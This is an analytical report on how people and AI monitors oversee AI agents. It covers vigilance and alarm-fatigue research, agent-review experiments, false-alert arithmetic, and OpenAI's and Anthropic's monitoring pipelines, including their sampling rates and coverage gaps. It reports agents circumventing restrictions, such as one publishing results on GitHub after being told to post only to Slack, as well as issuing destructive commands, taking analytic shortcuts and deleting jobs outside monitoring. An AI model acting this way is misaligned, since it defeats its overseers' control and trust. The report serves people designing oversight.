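Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images, somewhat like baggage X-rays, for a target. When targets were rare, the volunteers missed a much larger share of them than when half the images contained one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who keep finding nothing stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

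Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses were slips of the hand by people who had got used to pressing the "nothing there" key. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that in harder searches people missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Fleck and Mitroff's explanation matters for approval prompts because someone who clicks "approve" out of habit often can't take it back. A monitoring tool could also give reviewers a moment to reopen an alert they have dismissed, which takes very little effort.

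Time on watch also matters. To study why radar operators missed signals, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the watch went on, an effect now called the vigilance decrement. Psychologists still disagree about whether boredom or mental strain causes it, and about how far it extends to real jobs, which are more varied than watching a dial.

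The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study resembles this decline, but its cause may be different. Mackworth's volunteers spent nearly all their time waiting, while Anthropic's testers kept making decisions and may have formed a habit of approving. Rest breaks might help a tired watcher but would do little to change that habit.

People also tend to check automation less when it is reliable, which researchers call "complacency". Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, and that experts show it as well as novices. In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge (1983) observed that automating the routine part of a job leaves a person to supervise, and takes away the practice they would need to step in when the automation fails.

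Checking a good agent less is sometimes reasonable, but the person then has to judge when to start checking again. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Passi and Singh conclude that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. She had only one car to monitor, but her job also included checking diagnostic messages on an in-car screen and tagging events for later review.

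The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, found that Uber's operator was looking at her phone before the crash. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The Board also faulted Uber for not doing enough to prevent complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely reviewed how operators had behaved on earlier drives, although it had the means to do so.

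The crash shows that an operator assigned full-time to a single machine may still not watch it, though one case can't show how often operators look away. This matters for any plan to improve monitoring by lowering the number of agents per person. Uber also rarely reviewed its operators' work, which is the more practical lesson for an organisation with agents. A supervisor who never samples a reviewer's work won't find out about lapses until there is an accident.

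### Experiments with coding and browsing agents

Recent experiments with AI agents suggest that people also miss faults while they are working hard to find them. Dissanayake and colleagues gave six short programming tasks to each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function, and the participant had to decide whether to hand it over. In a third of the tasks, the code was correct. In another third, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained why. In the rest, the researchers had planted a "silent defect", an error that passed the checks. They warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

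Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict misses. Time spent was a better indicator, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks whose defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on the others.

Nearly everyone checked something beyond the automatic tests, so laziness doesn't explain the misses. The researchers traced where each attempt stopped:

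- In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one extra check.
- In 40, they checked a risk that was relevant to the task. Most other checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent whether the code was right.
- In 35, the check produced evidence of the defect.
- In 30, participants recognised what the evidence meant. They went on to fix 26 of those defects, and found the other two by less targeted checks or by reading the code.

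In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example did not reveal the error. A participant who thought to test refunds could have found it by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the balance should then have been zero.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed about 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An organisation may therefore gain less than it expects from staffing its monitoring with people who have used agents a lot but don't know the work.

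Finding out about past misses may help too. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They ran extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to the defect. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from suspecting a trap. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second comparison included only six people, so it is weak evidence.

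*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of displays that might help people oversee an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once with the ordinary display, which listed the agent's steps, screenshots and summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent had failed to find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, when the browser had added only two.

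The second study compared three types of summary of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow, but an agent can carry out a step badly even when its plan is sensible.

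The third study compared the ordinary display with one that combined the checklist, highlighted steps and links to the evidence. People who found an error took an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds with the new display and 4 minutes 31 seconds with the ordinary one. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%. Judging by the published averages, this was a difference of two answers out of 48, because people wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Those who accepted wrong answers were more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 rather than 3.6.

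Researchers prepared the highlights by hand, following the agent's own account, so when the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the checklist marked it as met. These green check marks may have reassured people. With 12 participants, the study was too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy. Still, it gives buyers good reason to ask vendors how many planted errors people found with a new dashboard, because users could become faster and more satisfied while missing just as many errors.

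### What practitioners do

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much checking it will need. In a test the paper also cites, two systems' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone, but people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

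*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers set limits in advance, plan with the agent, monitor it while it works and review the result. To save effort, some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, which makes it easy to miss silent defects like those in *Looks Fine to Me*.

The biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied was stricter about method. The team tested agents on ordinary research tasks and examined their outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching them continuously. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. It used data from only one fly. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how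 the agent had reached its result.

Passi and Singh describe a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. An auditor reading 250 words a minute would need about 29 minutes to read them.

The laboratory's lead researcher, whom the study calls Ryo, monitored an analysis without reading everything by checking whether it still matched the animal's behavior. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so in one task he plotted both. If the lines didn't rise and fall in turn, something had already gone wrong. The plot took seconds to read, but only someone who knew how flies walk would have thought of it. It could also miss small errors. If the agent moved data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one, every label could shift by a single video frame and the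 plot would still look right.

The team also debated how much the prompt should steer the agent. A sparse prompt left the agent to choose its own method, which made its wrong assumptions easier to see. A detailed prompt prevented known mistakes but took the researchers more work, and one of them worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into what was supposed to be a test. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed one cost more to run. The worry about giving away the solution doesn't apply outside a test. A bank that knows how its agent should treat conflicting addresses can put that in the instructions, which gives its reviewers one specific thing to check.

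### From experiments to text logs

None of these experiments had people read logs of other people's agents for a whole shift, as staff on a monitoring desk must, so some of the findings apply to that work better than others.

The vigilance decrement applies most directly to live watching. The double step in Mackworth's clock test was visible only for a moment, as is a line in a fast-scrolling log. Someone reviewing a finished trajectory can take a break and reread, so a moment's inattention doesn't lose the evidence, though fatigue can still make them skim.

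The rarity of failures is likely to be a bigger problem at a monitoring desk than in these experiments. Half the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study were wrong, and two-thirds of the tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study contained a defect, but only ten of the hypothetical 10,000 trajectories from earlier contain a failure. If the low-prevalence effect holds for text, reviewers who read randomly chosen trajectories would miss a larger share of failures than the laboratory participants did. This is an inference from image searches, since neither study varied how often the agent failed.

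Log readers also know less about the task than the participants in these experiments did. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had the requirements, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants could open the browser and do the task themselves. An analyst reading the log of a stranger's agent may not know what the stranger wanted, which makes an honest mistake hard to recognise. But some of the failures analysts encounter will be more obvious than the defects in the experiments, which the researchers designed to be subtle.

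Filtering can make failures more common among the trajectories people review. About 7% of the hypothetical monitor's alerts are real failures, compared with 0.1% of all trajectories. Based on the search experiments, its reviewers should be more likely to recognise a failure, unless they get so used to false alerts that they dismiss every alert.

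## Filtering millions of agent records down to what people can read

About 7% of the hypothetical monitor's alerts were real because only one trajectory in a thousand contained a failure. In a large deployment, serious failures may be a thousand times rarer, so even a monitor with excellent test results can produce far more alerts than anyone could open.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an organisation's agents produce 10 million trajectories a month, ten of which contain a real failure. Its monitor flags 90% of failures and 0.1% of harmless trajectories, so each month it flags nine real failures and about 10,000 harmless trajectories. Someone who opens an alert has about one chance in 1,100 of seeing a real failure, and reviewing all the alerts at 15 minutes each takes about 2,500 hours a month.

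Better sensitivity would hardly help, since a monitor that caught all ten failures would still produce 10,000 false alerts. The false positive rate matters far more. To reach a precision of *P*, a monitor needs a false positive rate no higher than

*f* = *s* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *P*) / *P*

where *s* is again the sensitivity and *p* the share of trajectories that contain a failure. For half the alerts to be real, this monitor could wrongly flag only nine trajectories in 10 million.

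*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that when intrusions into computer systems are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the thing it tests for is. Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers wrote a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. If detection software caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% would be real. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the software caught every intrusion.

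When Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests, several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Those detectors are a poor guide to today's AI monitors, which can use the context of an action, but the arithmetic still applies. Axelsson expected the problem to grow because faster computers would produce more records without a proportional rise in intrusions. More agents doing routine work would have the same effect.

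Axelsson had to assume how often intrusions happened, and failure rates for agents are nearly as uncertain. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from the company's own monitoring. The model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses) and transferred data without authorization in fewer than 0.0002%, or two in a million. One failure in a million trajectories is therefore a reasonable guess for rare, serious failures, and too low for milder ones. But these rates include only failures that the monitoring detected, and they are per completion, while one trajectory can contain hundreds of completions.

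That difference in what people count can also make a false positive rate misleading. Suppose a monitor checks each action separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent, a harmless trajectory of 200 actions has a 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18% chance of at least one false flag. With 10 million such trajectories a month, the monitor would flag about 1.8 million of them, compared with 10,000 if the 0.1% rate applied to whole trajectories. A buyer should ask whether a vendor's quoted rate is per action or per trajectory.

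### Adding a second filter

A second monitor can reread whatever the first one flags. It has only about 10,000 trajectories to read, so the organisation can afford a slower model and give it more context. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real failures and 1% of the false alerts:

| | Real failures left | Harmless trajectories left | Hours to read, at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10 | 9,999,990 | 2.5 million |
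| After the first filter | 9 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| After the second filter | 8 | 100 | 27 |

About one alert in 13 is now real, as with the earlier monitor, even though failures are a thousand times rarer. But achieving this means missing one more failure, so two of the ten never reach a person.

A third filter with the same rates would remove nearly all the remaining false alerts and save another 25 hours. It would also miss almost one more real failure a month on average, about as many as the second filter missed while saving nearly 2,500 hours. Most organisations should prefer to spend the 25 hours on review rather than miss the extra failure.

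Claude Code's auto mode uses this design in its two-pass classifier. Anthropic's published error rates imply that the second pass kept about 89% of the real oversteps the first had caught and about 5% of the false alarms. A second filter with these rates would leave about 470 false alerts a month instead of 100, and the reading would take 120 hours instead of 27.

The example also assumes that the two filters' errors are independent. If the vendor measured the second filter's 1% false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, that rate may not hold for the 10,000 false alerts, which are the harmless trajectories that looked most like failures. The second filter will probably flag a legitimate bulk deletion if the first one did. If it kept 20% of the false alerts, people would need 500 hours to read the remaining 2,000. All 10,000 would remain if both filters flagged the same harmless trajectories.

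Overlap between the filters does less damage with real failures. The nine that the first monitor flagged are probably the more obvious ones, so the second may flag all nine too. The second monitor can't recover the tenth because the first never passes it on.

An organisation therefore needs to test the whole chain of filters on its own kind of work and count how many known failures reach a person. If a vendor or developer reports only how often the first monitor flags a planted failure, that rate includes failures that a later filter discards before anyone reads them.

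Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false alerts as deeply as correct detections. If one nightly backup job caused 4,000 of the 10,000 false alerts, giving the monitor a description of what that job normally does could save 1,000 hours a month. But the monitor might then be more likely to miss an agent that misbehaved during the backup.

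### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI described in March 2026 how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reads the full record of each session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and everything its tools returned. The model assigns suspicious sessions a category and severity level, and alerts the safety and security staff who investigate them.

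In five months the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many during deliberate tests by OpenAI. No real conversation triggered a highest-severity alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as an agent coherently scheming against its users.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most one trajectory in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. Even if all those alerts were false, the false positive rate at that level was at most 0.005%, a twentieth of the rate in the example. Either a very good monitor or a mediocre one with a high threshold could produce so few alerts.

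The system covers more than 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, but up to 20,000 of 20 million trajectories could still fall outside it. These come mainly from bespoke or local setups. People who build their own setups are probably doing unusual work, so the uncovered trajectories may contain more than their share of the failures.

The monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, and a person still has to open any alert after that. If an agent does something harmful in the first hour of an eight-hour session, the monitor may not flag it for another seven and a half hours. Because the review happens after the session, it suits harm that takes days to build up. Tarre reports that OpenAI wants to shorten the delay and might eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

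OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how many failures the monitor misses in real traffic. Its best evidence is that the monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. Employees are more likely to report obvious failures, though, so this is weak evidence about subtle ones. Even if employees had reported 30 incidents and the monitor had flagged them all, it could plausibly still miss up to 10% of such incidents. The monitor also got a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI acknowledges that this was easier in several respects than monitoring real work.

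The alerts helped OpenAI prevent some later failures. After one agent repeatedly tried to get around an access restriction, OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

### Runs that last for days

Waiting until a session ends to review it makes little sense when an agent works for a week. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes problems with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods.

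In one case, OpenAI told the model to post some research results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a way around this and published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several other people working on the same public benchmark had already seen the method and used it. A monitor that followed the run could have alerted someone during that hour, while one that waited for the session to end would have been too late to prevent the publication.

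OpenAI also found that each step in a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Checking actions one at a time is therefore unsuitable for long runs, because it can miss a harmful sequence and raises more false flags as the run gets longer.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and decides whether the model should continue. This means the user does the triage rather than a central team, and the user knows what they asked for but also wants the work finished.

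To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The incident was low-severity judged by its outcome, because the command timed out before it took effect, but a monitor should be able to catch such an action before anyone knows the outcome.

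OpenAI says it made the first version of the new monitor deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often without weakening the safeguards. That can't be confirmed without the monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate, which OpenAI doesn't give.

### Anthropic's sampling

Anthropic reads only a sample of much of its internal traffic. It described this monitoring in a Risk Report published on 14 August 2026, which covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A security blogger's analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists two monitors, both of which process records after the fact. One is given only what the model wrote, while the other is also given the prompt it was responding to.

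| Internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

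The monitor that covers the most agent activity has the least information for judging it. An agent's output may be enough to reveal that the agent plans to break a rule. But the monitor would not see an instruction planted in a web page, and it may be unable to tell whether the user asked for a deletion.

How much sampling matters depends on how often a failure repeats. If a failure leaves traces in *k* records and the monitor reads a random share *r* of all records, the chance that it reads at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *r*)*ᵏ*:

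| Share of records read | Traces in 1 record | Traces in 10 records | Traces in 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

Reading 5% of records is enough to discover that a new model habitually ignores its limits, but it is very likely to miss a single incident, such as an agent deleting a database. Even if the monitor reads the record of that incident, it may not flag it, or the second filter may discard the flag.

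Anthropic's coverage of long runs is better than the table suggests. About half of the text from its agent software passes through the fuller monitor at some point, probably because each request an agent sends to the model usually repeats the earlier conversation, so a single sampled request can show the monitor much of the run.

A second stage removes false positives and passes about 50 trajectories a week to researchers, who read them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March looking for weaknesses in the pipeline. The tester found several that Anthropic had not known about, and the company has fixed some of them.

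The monitoring system did not cover some agents. One employee, whose AI use Anthropic did not log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started other unmonitored agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which people discovered because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this.

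A filter can also stop working without anyone noticing. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors who gave feedback on its models. The same setting also turned off the log of what the filters would have flagged, so nothing reached review. These were contractors' chats rather than agents' work, and when Anthropic later checked the stored transcripts, it found no concerning misuse. But an agent monitor could fail in the same way, and reviewers could mistake its empty queue for a lack of problems. A simple precaution is to count the records that enter and leave each filter every day, and alert someone if either number drops sharply.

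Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents running its frontier models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). The sampling rates above therefore describe the system in July.

The same post acknowledged a gap in the monitoring of evaluations, the tests that developers run on models before release. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the company would notice a badly misbehaving model, because it took a later, large-scale review to discover that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's coverage, but it applies less to how well the monitors judge the records they do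 read.

### How the two systems compare

| | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 99.9% of internal coding traffic | From all of some agent traffic down to 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic |
| Delay | Monitor reviews a session within 30 minutes of its end | Monitors read records afterwards |
| Human load | About 1,000 moderate alerts in five months | About 50 trajectories a week |

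OpenAI's 1,000 alerts average about 46 a week, so people at the two companies receive almost the same number of cases. If each case took 15 minutes, either company would spend about 12 hours a week on review, though a single serious case could easily take longer than 12 hours.

The two companies monitor different traffic and set their own thresholds, perhaps to suit the size of their review teams, so the similarity doesn't mean that their agents fail equally often. Anthropic's number may also have risen since August. If the company reads more records and keeps the same filters, more alerts will reach people.

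OpenAI's approach is better suited to catching a rare, single failure because it doesn't depend on whether the sample included the right record. Anthropic's 25% sampling rate for high-impact tool calls looks low, since those calls are the most likely to do lasting damage. The other monitor partly makes up for this by reading all the extended-reasoning output from common agent software. Neither system is fast enough to help with harm that takes only minutes. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic added a separate classifier that blocks certain actions during evaluations before the model carries them out.

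All the figures in the comparison are self-reported, and those for Anthropic's sampling come second-hand from the blogger's analysis. Neither company's figures show what share of real failures a person sees, which is needed to compare the systems.

### Letting AI do the first reading

The best argument for letting AI models read the records first is that there are too many for people to read. A team that read 1,000 randomly chosen trajectories a month would spend 250 hours on them and have about one chance in a thousand of finding any of the ten failures in the example. People are also not obviously better at spotting problems, since the classifier in Anthropic's study of permission prompts stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Letting models read first also helps protect privacy, because OpenAI's staff see only the sessions that look problematic.

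The main worry is that a monitor may share blind spots with the agent it monitors, especially if the two run on similar models. OpenAI's experience is mildly reassuring, since its own model flagged everything that employees had noticed in the work of its agents. However, that comparison cannot reveal failures that both the employees and the monitor missed.

An organisation can miss fewer failures by running two different monitors on every trajectory and passing on anything either one flags. If each catches 90% of failures, together they catch 99% when their misses are unrelated, but still only 90% when they miss the same failures. Either way, the organisation could have up to 20,000 false alerts a month to filter instead of 10,000. A second monitor is therefore worth paying for only if it makes different mistakes from the first, which may not be the case with two versions of the same model.

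Fixed rules are an easy way to get that difference. Security researchers have long distinguished between signature detection, which looks for behaviour defined in advance as bad, and anomaly detection, which looks for anything unusual. Axelsson notes that researchers proposed combining the two as early as 1988. A rule that alerts someone to every deletion in a live database will do so however reasonable the agent's explanation sounds. Such rules are weaker against new kinds of behaviour. In one large test that Axelsson reviewed, signature detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were of new kinds.

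Human reviewers can also discard real failures. When Anthropic checked the tasks it uses to train models, it found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags from its automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. The company was creating tasks faster than it could vet them, and is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. If the people reading the 108 alerts in the example wrongly dismissed a quarter of the real ones, they would miss two more failures, as many as the two monitors missed together.

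## Designing alerts that people still act on

A reviewer who has closed twelve false alerts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false. In an experiment by Bliss and colleagues (1995), most participants' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that had been true. Of the hypothetical monitor's 108 alerts, eight point to real failures, so a reviewer who did the same would investigate about 7% of the alerts. If she chose them at random, she would probably find at most one of the eight failures.

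Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts or answer them late after many false ones. It happens both because people stop believing the alerts and because they run out of time to check them. Making alerts more accurate helps restore trust, but people who are short of time also need fewer alerts, because even a true one takes time to read.

### Hospital alarms

In 2010 a hospital patient went into cardiac arrest and died after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and US officials concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) describe the case in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* and then count the alarms that intensive care nurses face.

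A study at the University of California, San Francisco, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients over 31 days. There were about 2.6 million, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signaled six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. A patient could set off an alarm by brushing their teeth.

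One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms checked. The patient's heartbeat produced a weak signal at most of the electrodes, which caused many false alarms for a slow or stopped heart, although the signal at the chest electrode was strong enough. Without that patient, at least about 80% of the alarms were still false. Another patient's heart rate hovered between 130 and 135 and the alarm limit was 130, so the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. The nurse could have raised the limit and silenced the repeated alerts for an irregular rhythm that everyone already knew about, but left the settings alone.

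Many true alarms didn't call for treatment either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the researchers confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Only 12 of the episodes lasted the 30 seconds that would justify treatment, but all 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who had learned from experience that these alarms rarely matter could have ignored one of those 12.

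*Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, cites an estimate that nurses in intensive care spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured how quickly nurses responded to alarms, which Drew and colleagues did not. They filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found slower responses after more alarms that needed no action. Busier shifts could partly explain this, since they have more alarms and leave less time for each. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers still lack evidence on how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue, and have not agreed on how to measure fatigue. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, those who worked more than eight days a month reported no significantly greater fatigue than those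 who worked fewer. However, the number of days worked is only a rough indication of how many alarms a nurse hears.

Hospitals can remove a lot of alarms. A cardiac ward in Boston got rid of most of its audible alarms by changing the default settings (Whalen et al., 2014). It is much harder to show that this saves lives, because deaths from missed alarms are rare on any one ward. A ward could halve its alarms and have no such deaths in the year before or the year after. The hospital evidence is good on how many alarms are useless and fair on whether the useless ones slow people down, but weak on how much harm a given reduction would prevent.

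### Limits in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have numerical limits on how many alarms one control room operator should receive. The limits come mainly from EEMUA 191, a guide by a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. According to the equipment maker ABB, they first appeared in 1999 and 2009. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the guide's fourth edition. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets out targets from both:

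| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per operator console in normal running | About 1 in ten minutes | More than 2 in ten minutes |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms left active for a long period, such as a day | Under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | Under 1% | More than 5% |

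An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. A working definition is that a flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

The target of one alarm per ten minutes is based on the assumption that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. This is a planning estimate, not an experimental result, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust the numbers to their own situation.

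The centre also observes that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable. They need them most when something goes wrong, which is when most alarm systems fail. The standard example is the explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes a barrage of alarms that went on for five hours before the explosion. The operators faced hundreds of alarms in the last minutes.

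HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists other problems besides too many alarms, including screens that gave no overview of the process, a valve that was shut while the control system showed it open, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would not have corrected the information about the valve, but they might have given operators time to question it.

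### What security analysts mean by "false"

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 and interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch computer systems for attacks. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often produce false positives. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and estimates varied widely. One survey participant found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, while another judged 50 of every 200 to be legitimate.

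Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people count as false. Analysts separated false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened, from what one of them called "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, a tool may flag every outdated copy of Java at a company that knowingly keeps old versions. The researchers concluded that most of the supposed 99% were benign triggers. They interviewed people at only seven centres, five of them in Britain, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. The distinction still applies well to agents.

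Suppose a monitor flags an agent for deleting 4,000 files. If the agent only listed the files, the monitor misread the log and its developers need to fix it. If the agent deleted them because a user had asked it to clear an old project, the monitor lacked information about the request. When a reviewer closes both kinds of alert as "false positive", the developers can't tell which problem to fix. A separate button for each case would solve this.

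Experienced analysts can often sort true alarms from false ones without being able to say how. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees' decisions were correct 83% of the time, but they hardly ever justified them correctly. The 83% is a rough figure because only 12 people took part. The participants also knew that someone would ask about each decision, which an analyst near the end of a shift does not expect. Neither this study nor the interviews establish how often analysts close alerts unread. An organisation can get a first indication of how often its own analysts do so by recording how long each alert stays open on screen.

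### An owner and an action for every alert

Knight Capital's 97 error emails went to a group of staff, but nobody was responsible for responding to them. HSE recommends that every alarm have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. IChemE (2021), the professional body for chemical engineers, adds that normal events such as a pump stopping should not appear as alarms.

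If nobody can say what a person should do on receiving an alert about an agent, the event belongs in the log instead. An agent that fails to open a file and tries again needs no human response, but if it copies client records to an outside address, someone needs to cut off its access. Each alert should go to one named person on duty, and to a second if the first has not opened it within a few minutes.

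If an organisation strictly requires a detailed response plan for every alert, it will lose the alerts that might matter most, because nobody can plan in detail for a failure they have not imagined. It can keep a general alert for strange behaviour, with instructions to pause the run, read the last few steps and ask the user what they wanted. It should also consider who is responsible for each alert, since a user who is keen to see the task finished may approve an action that a colleague would stop.

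### Grouping alerts

A few causes usually produce a large share of the alerts. Drew and colleagues' patient with the weak signal is an extreme case, but industrial plants have the same problem on a smaller scale. In a dissertation on a site that had never managed its alarms, Snelgar estimated that improving the worst ones could reduce the alarm rate by 40%.

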